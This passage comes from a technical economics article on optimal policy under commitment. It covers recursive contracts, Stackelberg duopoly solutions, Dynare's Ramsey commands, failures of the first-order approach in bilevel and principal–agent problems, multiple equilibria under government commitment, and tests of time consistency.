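where $k'$ is next period's capital and the planner maximises over everything feasible today. This fails in the tax economy for the reason that Kydland and Prescott gave in 1977. Capital alone does not determine what is feasible today, because consumption also depends on the tax that households expect tomorrow.

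Marcet and Marimon's repair is to regroup the Lagrangian. The Euler equation for period $t-1$ contains $u'(c_t)R_t$, which depends only on things that happen in period $t$. Moving each such term to its own period makes the planner's objective in period $t$

$$u(c_t)+v(g_t)+m_{t-1}u'(c_t)R_t-m_tu'(c_t).$$

Nothing in this expression refers to the future. It does refer to the past, but only through $m_{t-1}$, so that multiplier can serve as a second state alongside capital. If $\mu$ denotes the value inherited from last period, the planner's problem becomes

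$$W(k,\mu)=\min_{m\ge 0}\ \max_{c,g,k'}\left\{u(c)+v(g)+\mu u'(c)R(k,g)-mu'(c)+\beta W(k',m)\right\},$$

subject to the resource constraint. The minimisation enforces the household's condition. If the planner picked a path on which $\beta u'(c_{t+1})R_{t+1}$ was less than $u'(c_t)$, raising $m$ would push the value down without limit, so the solution excludes such paths. Marcet and Marimon write the Euler equation as a weak inequality, since an exact equality would leave no room inside the constraint set for their theorem to work with, and they show that in the usual case the solution is the same.

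The Ramsey plan is the solution that starts from $W(k_0,0)$. At every later date, the same function gives the best choices for the current $k$ and $\mu$. Commitment here means letting $\mu$ evolve as the solution prescribes and never resetting it to zero.

How the new state evolves depends on how many future periods the constraint involves. An Euler equation links two periods, so $\mu$ is last period's multiplier. Other constraints involve the whole future. Marcet and Marimon give the example of partners who share risk and invest together, any of whom may leave if their expected lifetime utility falls below what they could get alone. In this case the multipliers accumulate, so that $\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+m_t$. The planner starts with a given weight on each partner's utility and increases it whenever that partner would otherwise leave. The increase is permanent, so the partner also receives more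 consumption in later periods, which takes fewer resources than keeping them with a single large payment.

Another approach carries the promise itself as the state. In the tax economy this would be the promised value of $u'(c_t)R_t$, which each period's planner would have to deliver. Marcet and Marimon point out that the modeller then has to work out which promises the economy could keep and find the best initial promise in a separate step. Using the multiplier as the state avoids both tasks, because its starting value is always zero. They concede that promised values are better suited to describing the whole set of outcomes that incentives allow and, at the time they wrote, to problems with private information.

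Sukiasyan (2021), in *Bailouts and Redistribution*, applies recursive contracts to financial regulation. In his model, "experts" borrow from workers through deposits and invest in capital. A planner can tax labour, deposits and purchases of capital, and gives all the revenue to the experts. The full problem has eight constraints, but most of them can go. Each tax appears in an equation that the planner can satisfy by setting that tax after choosing everything else. The price of capital drops out in a similar way. Apart from limits on borrowing and the equations for production and investment, what remains is one forward-looking constraint, which combines the workers' budget with their first-order conditions:

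$$\beta E_t[u_c(C_{t+1},L_{t+1})]D_{t+1}=u_c(C_t,L_t)(D_t-C_t)-u_l(C_t,L_t)L_t,$$

where $C$ is workers' consumption, $L$ is their labour, $D$ is their deposits, and $u_c$ and $u_l$ are the derivatives of their utility with respect to consumption and labour. Its multiplier joins capital, deposits and two shocks as the fifth state. Sukiasyan then solves the recursive problem numerically and works backwards to the taxes.

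He finds that the best tax on purchases of capital is zero. Changing how much the experts invest could help only by moving interest rates and wages, and the other two taxes already achieve all the worthwhile gains from doing so. Most of the money for the experts comes from the tax on deposits, which lowers the interest rate workers receive. The planner lets experts borrow more than they would without policy, and supports them after a bad shock.

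Marcet and Marimon's method needs a saddle point, which is a plan and a set of multipliers such that the plan maximizes the Lagrangian given the multipliers, and the multipliers minimize it given the plan. A saddle point is guaranteed to exist if the problem is convex and the constraints leave some slack. A problem is convex if averaging two feasible plans gives another feasible plan that is at least as good as the worse of them. Marcet and Marimon acknowledge that Ramsey problems are convex only under restrictive assumptions. If a saddle point exists, it solves the original problem even without convexity, which is why the method often works in practice. Marcet and Marimon (2019), the version published in *Econometrica*, likewise states the result under "standard general conditions".

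Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2025), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, show how the recursion can fail when the problem is not convex. In their first example, an employer makes payments $c_1$ and $c_2$, each between 0 and 1, to a worker who likes risk. The payments must satisfy $c_1^2+\beta c_2^2\ge 0.8$. With $\beta=0.95$, the cheapest fixed payments are 0.894 in the first period and nothing in the second. The recursion, with the minimisation on the outside, gives a cost of 0.8, which no fixed payments can achieve, because it solves a different problem in which the employer may pay at random. A lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.8 in the first period has this expected cost.

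In a tax model such lotteries make little sense, because households would have to commit to their plans before the draw and their budgets would fail to balance in some outcomes. Shen and colleagues show that maximising first and minimising second gives the value of a more sensible problem, in which households see the current tax before they act and only future taxes are random. In the employer's case, this allows a lottery over the second payment alone, which costs 0.842 on average. They report that random taxes can even help a government, because a small chance of a very high tax lowers current interest rates and lets it borrow cheaply to finance its spending.

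### Solving linear-quadratic problems in two steps

When the constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, the drawbacks of carrying promises as states largely disappear, and a short method solves the problem without multipliers. QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans* describes the method for a leader and a follower, and QuantEcon also applies it to a government's Ramsey plan for money growth.

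Let $z_t$ hold the variables inherited from the past, $x_t$ the follower's current choices and $u_t$ the leader's. Stack the first two as $Y_t=(z_t,x_t)$. The follower's Euler equations, solved for next period's choices, take their place beside the ordinary equations of motion:

$$Y_{t+1}=AY_t+Bu_t.$$

The leader minimises the discounted sum of $Y_t'HY_t+u_t'Qu_t$, where $H$ and $Q$ are matrices of weights.

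The first step treats the follower's initial choice $x_0$ as if it were inherited too. The problem is then a standard one in control theory. Bellman's equation holds, the leader's value is $-Y_0'PY_0$, and the matrix $P$ solves the Riccati equation

$$P=H+\beta A'PA-\beta^2A'PB(Q+\beta B'PB)^{-1}B'PA.$$

The leader's best action is $u_t=-FY_t$, with $F=\beta(Q+\beta B'PB)^{-1}B'PA$.

The second step chooses the best $x_0$. Divide $P$ into blocks that match $z$ and $x$, and set the derivative of the value with respect to $x_0$ to zero:

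$$P_{21}z_0+P_{22}x_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_0=-P_{22}^{-1}P_{21}z_0.$$

That derivative is the multiplier on the forward-looking variable, apart from a constant factor, so the second step imposes the same starting condition as before. In the monetary example, $P_{22}$ is 1.752 and $P_{21}$ is $-1.139$. Initial inflation is therefore 0.65 for a unit shock, as the multipliers also gave. (The minus sign in the formula for $x_0$ is missing from Chatelain and Ralf's printed version.)

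Chatelain and Ralf extend the method to persistent outside shocks, which adds a matrix equation to the first step. They also recommend checking beforehand that policy can influence every forward-looking variable and that the shocks do not grow too fast. Random disturbances do not change the rule in linear-quadratic problems, so the modeller can solve them as if the future were certain.

### A duopoly worked through

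QuantEcon applies the two steps to the duopoly whose follower's marginal revenue appeared earlier. The price is $10-2(q_1+q_2)$, where $q_1$ is the output of firm 1, the follower, and $q_2$ is the output of firm 2, the leader. Changing output by $v$ costs a firm $120v^2$, and the discount factor is 0.96. Both firms start with an output of 1, at which the price is 6 and each firm earns 6 per period.

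Suppose that the follower plans slightly more output for next period. The change costs $240v_{1,t}$ at the margin now. Next period it brings in marginal revenue and saves $240v_{1,t+1}$ of the cost of expanding then. The follower's Euler equation is therefore

$$240v_{1,t}=0.96\left[10-4q_{1,t+1}-2q_{2,t+1}+240v_{1,t+1}\right],$$

or, after dividing by 240,

$$v_{1,t}=0.04-0.016q_{1,t+1}-0.008q_{2,t+1}+0.96v_{1,t+1}.$$

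This equation, with $q_{1,t+1}=q_{1,t}+v_{1,t}$, is all that the leader needs to know about the follower. Solving it forward, and ruling out paths on which output explodes, shows how the leader's plans affect the follower:

$$q_{1,t+1}=0.258+0.897q_{1,t}-0.0072\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}0.861^{\,j}q_{2,t+1+j}.$$

Each unit of output the leader plans for the future reduces the follower's output next period, and the effect shrinks by about 14% for each period of delay. The exponent in QuantEcon's closed-form version has the wrong sign, which would make the effect grow with delay and the sum infinite. This error does not affect the lecture's computations because they use the Euler equation.

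The inherited variables are the two outputs and a constant, and the forward-looking variable is the follower's change in output, $v_1$. With both outputs at 1, QuantEcon's matrix $P$ makes the leader's value

$$0.26+3912.8\,v_{1,0}-25556.2\,v_{1,0}^2.$$

To keep the follower from expanding at all in the first period, the leader would need a weighted average of future output, using the weights in the formula above, of 3.0. This would lower the price so much that the leader would earn almost nothing. The quadratic reaches its maximum of 150.03 at $v_{1,0}=0.077$, where that average is about 1.5.

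The leader determines the follower's first move only through the output path it announces. At the best path, the derivative of the leader's value with respect to $v_{1,0}$ is zero. One period later, the corresponding derivative is about 18.8, so a leader free to start again would gain by changing the plan.

The table compares the result with a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which neither firm leads and each adjusts its output based only on current outputs.

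| | Leader | Follower | Each firm when neither leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change in output | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.101 |
| Long-run output | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Discounted profit | 150.03 | 112.66 | 133.33 |

Leading raises one firm's discounted profit by 16.70 and lowers the other's by 20.67, so their combined profit falls by about 4. Buyers benefit in the long run because total output is 3.75 instead of 3.61, which lowers the price. The long-run outputs are the same as in a one-period Stackelberg game with the same demand, since adjustment costs vanish once output stops changing. Even the leader earns barely more than it would have if both firms had kept their starting output of 1 forever. Each would then have earned 6 per period, which has a discounted value of 150.

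QuantEcon also checks the solution by taking the leader's path as given and solving the follower's problem separately with an ordinary Bellman equation. This recovers the same path of output to within rounding error. The check is worth doing in any such problem, because a sign error in the Euler equation would make the two paths differ.

### What software automates

Dynare, a widely used program for solving dynamic economic models, can derive the planner's first-order conditions. The user enters the private sector's equilibrium conditions and the planner's one-period objective. The command `ramsey_model` then creates the multipliers, differentiates the Lagrangian and adds the resulting equations to the model. Simulating or estimating the expanded model requires other commands. Debian's *Partial_ramsey.mod*, an example file for the program, uses `ramsey_model` for an optimal monetary policy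 exercise from an earlier edition of Galí's textbook. A separate block, `ramsey_constraints`, sets bounds such as a floor on the interest rate.

The user still has to derive the followers' first-order conditions. Dynare differentiates the equations it is given without checking that they are the right ones, so it cannot detect an error such as giving a large firm the conditions of a price-taker. The user also has to supply the planner's discount factor, since the default in the 2017 manual is 1, meaning no discounting.

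The hardest part is often finding the steady state, the point at which all variables and multipliers stop changing, because Dynare approximates the solution around it. According to the Dynare manual, a numerical guess is rarely enough, and users should provide a formula for the steady state given the value of the policy instrument. Christiano and colleagues use such a formula in their procedure. They fix a rate of inflation and solve the $N-1$ private conditions for the other variables. The planner's $N$ conditions are linear in the $N-1$ multipliers, so an ordinary least-squares regression finds the multipliers that fit best. They then vary inflation until the fit is exact.

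Dynare differentiates the planner's problem using the original nonlinear constraints and approximates only afterwards. Approximating the constraints before optimising can rank policies wrongly because it discards terms that matter for welfare. However, the 2017 version handles policy without commitment only in linear models with quadratic objectives.

The starting values of the multipliers also affect the welfare calculation. The command `ramsey_policy` computes its approximation around the multipliers' steady-state values, as if the planner had made its commitment in the distant past. It then reports two welfare figures, one with the multipliers starting at their steady-state values and the other with them starting at zero. The second figure is the value of adopting the Ramsey plan today, including whatever the planner gains from surprising people in the first period. Anyone comparing a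 new Ramsey plan with another policy needs to know which figure they are using.

Dynare also assumes a single planner. In *Ramsey Problem with Two or More Social Planners*, a thread on Dynare's user forum, a user tried to give two countries separate objectives and instruments, got an error message, and was told that Dynare does not allow this. The model ran when one planner maximised the average of the two countries' welfare. The modeller has to derive at least one side's first-order conditions by hand to solve a game between two governments.

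## Checking that the constraints describe what agents will do

A planner can solve its problem correctly and still choose a plan that agents will not follow. An agent's first-order condition rules out gains only from small changes, so it can hold even when a large change would make the agent better off. When there are many agents, the announced policy may also be compatible with a worse equilibrium than the planned one.

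### Mirrlees's example

James Mirrlees, who had helped to revive Ramsey's tax theory, gave the best-known warning about first-order conditions. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, a paper he wrote in 1975, showed that a leader who uses the follower's first-order condition as a constraint may not find the solution. Ye and Zhu (2010), in *New Necessary Optimality Conditions for Bilevel Programs*, work through his example. The leader chooses $x$ to minimise

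$$(x-2)^2+(y-1)^2,$$

and the follower, who sees $x$, chooses $y$ to maximise

$$xe^{-(y+1)^2}+e^{-(y-1)^2}.$$

When $x$ is between about 0.34 and 2.90, the follower's payoff has two peaks, one near $y=-1$ with height about $x$ and one near $y=1$ with height about 1. The leader would like $x=2$ and $y=1$, but raising $x$ raises the peak near $y=-1$. Once $x$ passes 1, that peak is the higher one and the follower jumps to it.

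The first-order condition does not register the jump. Setting the derivative of the follower's payoff to zero gives

$$x=\frac{1-y}{1+y}e^{4y},$$

which is a smooth curve through both peaks and the valley between them. If the leader minimises its loss along this curve, the Lagrange conditions hold at three points. At $x=1.99$, $y=0.895$, the follower is on the lower peak. At $x=2.19$, $y=0.42$, it is at the bottom of the valley, where its payoff is at a local minimum. At $x=1.98$, $y=-0.98$, it is on the higher peak, but the leader's loss is large. The first point has the smallest loss, so the leader picks it.

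| | $x$ | $y$ | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, using the first-order condition | 1.99 | 0.895 | 0.011 |
| Realised, when the follower responds | 1.99 | −0.98 | 3.92 |
| Best attainable | 1 | 0.957 | 1.002 |

The follower gets 2.01 from its actual response, compared with the 1.04 it would get from the planned one. The leader loses almost four times as much as it needed to.

The true optimum is not one of the three points but lies at $x=1$, where the two peaks are equally high and the follower's choice is about to jump. If the follower stayed where it was, raising $x$ further would reduce the leader's loss at a rate of about 2. Because the loss still has a slope there, searching the curve for a zero derivative will not find the optimum.

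Checking second derivatives would not have prevented the leader's error either. The check would have ruled out the local minimum at $y=0.42$, but the planned response of 0.895 is a local maximum and would have passed.

### When the first-order condition is enough

The approach is safe if the follower's payoff is concave in its own choice, because the slope is then zero only at the top. The payoff of the worker who chose effort in response to a tax is concave, with a second derivative of $-1$ at every tax rate. The households that saved in the capital-tax economy also meet this condition, because their utility is concave and their budget is linear when they take prices and taxes as given. A tax rate that fell as a household's own capital rose could violate it, since after-tax income would then curve upward.

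A *bilevel program* is an optimisation problem with a constraint that some of its variables solve another optimisation problem. *Bilevel Transformations* (Dempe, 2023) gives the general rule for replacing that inner problem with its first-order conditions. The inner problem must be convex (for a follower who maximises, this means a concave payoff and a convex set of options) and must satisfy a regularity condition for every choice the leader could make. Even then, only the global optima of the original and reformulated programs are guaranteed to match.

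The regularity condition guards against the opposite error, in which the first-order conditions exclude a response that the follower would choose. Suppose a follower maximises $y$ subject to $y^2\le 0$. Its only option is $y=0$, but the first-order condition with a multiplier $s$ is $1-2sy=0$, which no $s$ satisfies at $y=0$. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Surrogate Value Function Formulation for Bilevel Optimization*, construct a problem in which the leader's best outcome depends on such a response, so the first-order approach misses that outcome. Linear budget constraints never cause this error.

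Concavity is harder to guarantee when the leader cannot see the follower's action. In the *principal–agent problem*, an employer cannot see a worker's effort and so pays a wage that depends on output. The employer, as leader, chooses a whole wage schedule, and that schedule affects whether the worker's problem is concave.

Suppose that effort $y$, between 0 and 1, costs the worker $y$ and brings success with probability $y^2$, so each extra bit of effort adds more than the last. Success is worth 3 to the employer, who pays a bonus $b$ for it. The worker's payoff is $by^2-y$, and the first-order condition, $y=1/(2b)$, gives the effort that minimizes it. The condition also implies that a smaller bonus brings more effort, so an employer who relies on it offers a bonus of 1/2 and expects full effort and a profit of 2.5. But full effort would earn the worker 1/2 at a cost of 1, so the worker does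 nothing and the profit is zero. The best bonus is 1, the smallest at which the worker is willing to exert full effort, and it leaves a profit of 2.

Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the approach "generally invalid" and identified two conditions that together make it valid. To see how they work, list the possible outputs from lowest to highest, and let $u_j$ be the worker's utility from the wage for output $j$. Let $F_j(y)$ be the probability that output is $j$ or lower, and $c(y)$ the cost of effort. With $n$ possible outputs, the worker's expected payoff is

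$$u_n-\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}(u_{j+1}-u_j)F_j(y)-c(y).$$

Rogerson's first condition, the *monotone likelihood ratio*, is that higher output is always stronger evidence of high effort. The employer then has reason to pay more for higher output, so the differences $u_{j+1}-u_j$ are not negative. The second condition is that every $F_j$ is convex, which means that effort reduces the chance of poor results at a diminishing rate. If both conditions hold and the cost of effort is also convex, the formula subtracts only convex functions from a constant, so the payoff is concave. The bonus example fails the second condition because its probability of failure, $1-y^2$, is concave.

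These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, found the second one too restrictive even for the basic model. He also pointed out that the pair does not work if the employer observes more than one measure of performance, and offered alternatives that do. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, found that the approach is broadly valid when the worker's outside option is at least moderately good, as it is when employers compete for workers. In their examples, it often fails when that option is poor.

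### Checking a solution and repairing it

A modeller who cannot prove concavity can still test the answer. If the regularity condition holds, every true best response satisfies the first-order conditions, so imposing them in place of the follower's full problem can only widen the leader's choices. The planned loss is therefore a lower bound on what the leader can achieve. If the follower, given the planned policy, would really choose the planned response, the leader has reached the bound and the plan is optimal. The test is to fix the policy and solve the follower's problem again, searching over all its options and not only those near the plan. In Mirrlees's example, this means fixing $x=1.99$ and comparing payoffs across all values of $y$, which immediately turns up $-0.98$. (The leader must also have found the global optimum of its own problem, or the planned loss is not a bound.)

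If the plan fails the test, the modeller has to add a constraint that rules out large deviations. Let $U(x,y)$ be the follower's payoff and $V(x)$ the highest payoff it can get when the leader chooses $x$. The constraint $U(x,y)\ge V(x)$ describes the follower's behaviour exactly, even without concavity. However, $V$ has a kink wherever the follower switches between peaks, and the usual multiplier conditions can fail at the optimum, as they do in Mirrlees's example. The leader would prefer $y$ to be slightly higher than 0.957, but the follower's payoff is flat in $y$ there, so no multiplier on this constraint can satisfy the first-order condition for $y$.

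Ye and Zhu therefore impose both constraints. The first-order condition accounts for small changes in $y$, and the comparison with $V(x)$ accounts for the jump. At the true optimum, the multiplier on the comparison is about 2.04, so if the follower received an extra 0.01 for staying at the peak the leader prefers, the leader could reduce its loss by about 0.02 by raising $x$ to about 1.01.

This method is hard to use because computing $V(x)$ requires solving the follower's whole problem for every $x$. Xu and colleagues avoid this by comparing $y$ with a single other point that satisfies the first-order conditions. Their method solved 82 of 109 test problems, compared with 61 and 64 for two methods that use only the first-order conditions. In Mirrlees's example, it came within about 0.015 of the true optimum.

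That last success depends on where the computation starts. Xu and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to the original problem only if the follower's problem is pseudoconvex (a weaker form of convexity), which Mirrlees's is not. If the comparison point is the bottom of the valley, $x=2$, $y=1$ would satisfy every constraint with no loss. If it is the rival peak, the formulation has a local solution near $y=0.973$, because $y$ has to be better than the rival peak but need not be the best choice nearby. This explains the reported error of 0.015.

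Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, keep the first-order condition but apply it only on the side of the jump where it is accurate. In Mirrlees's example, it describes the follower correctly when $x\le1$ and $y\ge0.5$. Within those limits, the best point on the curve is the true optimum. This explains why the ordinary approach fails, but it is less useful for finding a solution because the modeller must know where the follower switches. For hidden effort, Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, include the worker's alternative best responses in the optimisation. Their method needs the monotone likelihood ratio but not the other conditions for the first-order approach.

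### Corners and ties

A follower at the limit of its options need not satisfy the usual first-order condition. Take the worker whose effort is $1-t$, and add a second worker who also pays 0.6 in childcare for each unit of effort. The second worker's effort is $0.4-t$ if the tax is below 0.4, and zero if it is higher. The first-order condition for this worker, $z$ being effort, becomes three statements:

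$$z\ge0,\qquad z-(0.4-t)\ge0,\qquad z\,[z-(0.4-t)]=0.$$

The last is a *complementarity condition*. It says that either the worker does nothing or the ordinary first-order condition holds.

The either-or condition splits the government's problem into two cases, even though each worker's own problem is concave. If both work, revenue is $t(1.4-2t)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.245 at a tax of 0.35. If only the first works, the best tax is 0.5, as before, and revenue is 0.25. A government that maximises revenue should therefore drive the second worker out of the labour market, but a program that starts from a low tax and makes small improvements will stop at 0.35. The number of cases grows quickly when there are many agents and many limits. Ye and Zhu add that a standard regularity condition that ordinary Lagrange methods rely on never holds in such problems. A common numerical remedy is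 to let the product differ slightly from zero, solve the problem, and repeat with a smaller and smaller allowance.

The follower may also have more than one best response. At $x=1$ in Mirrlees's example, the follower is indifferent between $0.957$ and $-0.957$, but the leader's loss is 1.002 with the first and 4.83 with the second. The *optimistic* convention assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the *pessimistic* convention assumes the opposite. A planner who treats the follower's choice as one of its own variables is using the optimistic convention, perhaps without noticing. Under the pessimistic convention, this problem has no exact solution, because the leader's loss keeps falling as $x$ rises towards 1 but jumps to 4.83 at $x=1$. In practice the difference is small, since at $x=0.99$ the follower strictly prefers the response that the leader wants, and the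 loss is about 1.02.

### One policy, several equilibria

The Ramsey formulation selects the best competitive equilibrium and assumes, optimistically, that its associated policy will bring it about. But even if each household has a single best response to what it expects, households together could settle on more than one outcome under that policy. Bassetto (2005), in *Equilibrium and government commitment*, argues that whether a government can prevent this depends on exactly what it commits to.

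His main example has two periods. Households divide an endowment between consumption now, $c_1$, and investment, and the government later taxes the proceeds to pay for public spending, $G$. Bassetto leaves most of the functions general, but a numerical version is easy to build. Let the endowment be 1, let each unit invested return 4, and let utility be $2\sqrt{c_1}+2\sqrt{c_2}$ plus some separate benefit from public spending. At a tax rate of $\tau$, a household saves

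$$k=\frac{4(1-\tau)}{1+4(1-\tau)}.$$

If the government needs to raise 4/3, the Ramsey outcome is a tax of 1/2, the lowest that raises this amount, with each household saving 2/3.

Under what Bassetto calls *Ramsey timing*, the government commits to an action. It announces a tax of 1/2 and spending of 4/3, and households respond. The outcome appears to be unique because only one response is optimal, but this argument relies on households believing in a policy that the government could not carry out if they behaved differently. If every household saved nothing, for example, there would be no revenue to pay for the spending of 4/3.

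Under *Schelling timing*, named after Thomas Schelling's work on threats and promises, the government announces and commits to a feasible response to each level of total saving. Its choice of responses can determine whether the Ramsey outcome is the only equilibrium. If the government keeps the tax at 1/2 and spends whatever this raises, each household saves 2/3 whatever the others do, and the Ramsey outcome is the only equilibrium. If it instead keeps spending at 4/3 and adjusts the tax to pay for it, there is another equilibrium with a tax of 5/6 and saving of 2/5. Households that expect the higher tax save less, so the government needs that tax to pay for its spending.

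In some economies no government strategy can rule out a bad outcome. Suppose that public spending $G$ pays for the police, without whom nobody can enjoy later consumption, and that utility is $2\sqrt{c_1}+2\sqrt{Gc_2}$. The best tax is again 1/2. Each household saves 3/4, spending is 3/2, and utility is 4. But if nobody saves, utility is only 2. There is then no revenue to pay for police, so saving is pointless for any single household, and the government has no money with which to respond. This problem doesn't appear under Ramsey timing, because households that were certain public spending would be 3/2 would always save 3/4.

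Bassetto does not claim that the economy will get stuck in the bad equilibrium. With these numbers, that equilibrium is fragile, because a household would want to save nearly 0.04 if the others saved just 0.01.

Bassetto's model of government debt has bad equilibria that are less fragile. A government taxes output to repay foreign creditors, and the country loses access to imports if it defaults. With his numbers, and leaving out a small random shock to output, households produce $5(1-\tau)$ if they expect repayment and $1-\tau$ if they expect default. Suppose that, at each level of output, the government either repays with the lowest sufficient tax or defaults and taxes nothing, whichever gives people more reason to work. If the debt is below 0.8, only the good equilibrium exists. If the debt is 1, there are three equilibria, with output of 3.62, 1.38 and 1. In the second, low output requires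 a high tax that keeps output low, and in the third, the country defaults because people expected it to.

If a suitable strategy exists, a country needs institutions that hold the government to it. If none exists, tighter rules don't help and the government needs more options. Bassetto suggests securities that pay the government the missing tax revenue if output falls short. People would then have no reason to expect a default, so output would not fall short and the securities would never pay out.

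### How much commitment a unique outcome needs

Bassetto's governments always carry out the strategy they announce. Barthélemy and Mengus (2024) ask how much commitment is enough in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*. In their model, a government announces how it will respond to every level of private saving (or whatever else people choose). After people act, the government either does what it announced or incurs a fixed penalty for breaking its word. This penalty could represent embarrassment, a loss of reputation or the trouble of changing a law.

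To rule out an unwanted level of saving, the government must announce a response that would make each household want to save some other amount. The response must also be one that the government would carry out. Let $w(k,\tau)$ be welfare once people have saved $k$, let $\tau^*(k)$ be the best tax at that point, and let $D(k)$ be the set of feasible taxes that would make households want to depart from $k$. Barthélemy and Mengus define the *cost of controllability* as

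$$\rho=\sup_{k\neq\hat k}\ \inf_{\tau\in D(k)}\left[w(k,\tau^*(k))-w(k,\tau)\right],$$

where $\hat k$ is saving in the best outcome that the government would carry through. For each unwanted level of saving, the government finds the cheapest deterrent, and $\rho$ is the cost of the most expensive of these. If breaking its word costs the government more than $\rho$, it can make the best outcome the only one.

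They find that $\rho$ is often zero. When people can vary their choices continuously, a household in an unwanted equilibrium is at a point where saving a little more or less makes no difference to it. A slight change in the tax is enough to make it prefer one or the other. This change barely lowers welfare, because the tax was already at its best level, where welfare is almost flat.

The capital-tax example shows how small the cost can be. Households have an endowment of 1 and earn a return of 1 on savings, and the government must raise 0.1 by taxing capital or labour. Utility is $\frac14\ln c_1+c_2-l^2/2$, where $l$ is labour. Once people have saved, the government prefers to tax capital, since a labour tax discourages work. Without any commitment, the example has three equilibria.

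| Saving | Tax on capital | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.709 | 14% | 0.80 |
| 0.141 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.39 |

The government can remove the middle equilibrium by announcing that it will tax capital at 70% instead of 71% if saving is 0.141. Each household would then want to save 0.167, so 0.141 is no longer an equilibrium. A labour tax of about 0.13% makes up the lost revenue and lowers welfare by less than one millionth. The government can remove the worst equilibrium by promising a capital tax of 14% if nobody saves. It would lose no revenue by keeping this promise, because there would be no capital to tax.

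A small amount of commitment secures the best outcome the government is willing to carry out, which need not be the Ramsey plan. In this example, the Ramsey plan taxes capital at about 9% and labour at 3.6%, and the government would keep to it only if breaking its word carried a penalty of at least 0.00065. Nearly all the benefit of commitment here comes from coordinating what people expect, because avoiding the two worse equilibria raises welfare by at least 0.3, while moving from the best equilibrium to the Ramsey plan adds only about 0.001.

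The result depends on the government observing total saving exactly, because the announced tax changes abruptly at 0.141. If the government observes saving with some error, its response has to change gradually. Barthélemy and Mengus warn that a gradual rule in this example requires strong commitment, since the tax must stay well below its best level whenever saving is low. With their numbers, though, the largest loss from such a rule is about 0.0009, which is far more than a millionth but still small compared with what is at stake. Bassetto's debt model includes its random shock for the same reason, to stop the government from treating one exact level of output differently.

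The penalty for breaking promises must also generally be positive when people or governments choose between a few distinct options, because a slight change in policy may then change nobody's choice. Fixed costs of adjusting have a similar effect. In repeated interactions, people's reactions to past policy can reward a government for breaking its word, so the government needs more commitment to guarantee a single outcome. In the economy that needs police, no penalty would be high enough, because when nobody saves, the government has no feasible response that would make saving worthwhile.

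## Testing whether the optimal plan is time-consistent

A plan can fail even if followers respond exactly as the planner expects, because the planner may abandon it. The multipliers in the planner's solution show whether the planner would want to abandon the plan.

### From a multiplier to a test

In a game with one state variable, $x$, let $\lambda$ be the follower's costate. The function $V(x,\lambda)$ is the most the leader can gain from some date onward if the state is $x$ and the leader must choose a policy that makes the follower's costate equal to $\lambda$. *On Time Consistency in Stackelberg Differential Games* (Mino, 2001) derives the test from this function.

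As in Dockner and Neck's game, the leader in effect chooses $\lambda_0$ when it announces a path. With $x_0$ fixed by history, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\lambda}(x_0,\lambda_0)=0.$$

This derivative is $\mu$, the leader's multiplier on the follower's costate. As the plan proceeds, $x$ and $\lambda$ follow the paths set at the start, and $\mu$ changes with them. A leader who could choose again at date $t$ would face the original problem with $x_t$ in place of $x_0$. The leader would again pick the $\lambda$ that makes the derivative zero. If $\mu_t$ is already zero and $V$ is concave in $\lambda$, the old plan already gives that $\lambda$, and the leader keeps to the plan. Otherwise the leader gains by changing it.

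According to *How Should Control Theory Be Used by a Time-Consistent Government*, a government should account for the effects of expectations when it draws up its policy and ignore them when it applies the policy. This is why the multiplier usually moves away from zero.

The size of $\mu$ alone does not measure the temptation. The gain from starting again is approximately

$$\frac{\mu_t^2}{2\,|\partial^2V/\partial\lambda^2|},$$

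and exactly this if $V$ is quadratic. A large multiplier can therefore go with a small gain if the leader's value falls off steeply on either side of the best $\lambda$.

### A leader that starts again

In QuantEcon's duopoly, the follower's costate is 240 times its change in output, so the test can use the derivative of the leader's value with respect to either one. The derivative with respect to the change in output is zero at the start and 18.8 one period later. QuantEcon's solution implies that it reaches 300 in the long run, when the leader produces 2.50 and the follower 1.25. The leader then earns 6.25 per period, which has a discounted value of 156.25.

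QuantEcon compares this leader with a "reborn" one, who inherits the same outputs but discards the old plan. The reborn leader does better at every date after the first. At the long-run outputs, the gain is $300^2/(2\times51{,}112)$, or 0.88, about 0.6% of the leader's value.

The reborn leader collects this gain by announcing a temporary cut in output. With QuantEcon's numbers, its output falls by 0.04 in the first period and reaches about 2.34 after eleven periods, then gradually returns to 2.50. The follower expects the cut and expands, but only to about 1.31 because changing output is costly, so total output falls and the price rises.

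The original leader was producing more than was best for it given the follower's size, because the expectation of high output had kept the follower small. By the time outputs settle, that expectation has already had its effect. A leader that re-optimizes at that point assumes, however, that the follower will believe the new announcement as readily as the old one, whereas a follower that had seen one change of plan would have reason to expect another.

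### When the leader has no reason to start again

The working-paper version of *Time-Consistent Policies* by Karp and Lee (2000) distinguishes three ways policy affects what people do now. Past policy affects their wealth, current policy affects their immediate costs and rewards, and expected policy affects the value of what they carry into the future. Only expected policy can make the optimal plan time-inconsistent. If households always saved a tenth of their income, for example, a government could choose its taxes using ordinary control theory, because there would be no forward-looking constraint and no multiplier to reset. The plan is also time-consistent if the followers' actions do not affect the leader's payoff.

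A plan can be consistent even when expectations matter, provided that the government shares the households' objective and has good enough instruments. Take an economy like Cellini and Lambertini's, in which each household owns capital $k$, produces $Ak$ and consumes $c$. Its utility at each moment is $\ln c+\ln g$, where $g$ is public spending per household, and it discounts the future at the rate $\rho$. Suppose that the government pays for $g$ with a lump-sum tax, an amount that does not depend on the household's capital. The best possible allocation has

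$$c=g=\frac{\rho k}{2},$$

and the government can achieve it by announcing the right path for the tax. With $\rho=0.04$ and $A=0.10$, private and public consumption each take 2% of capital per year, and the economy grows by 6%.

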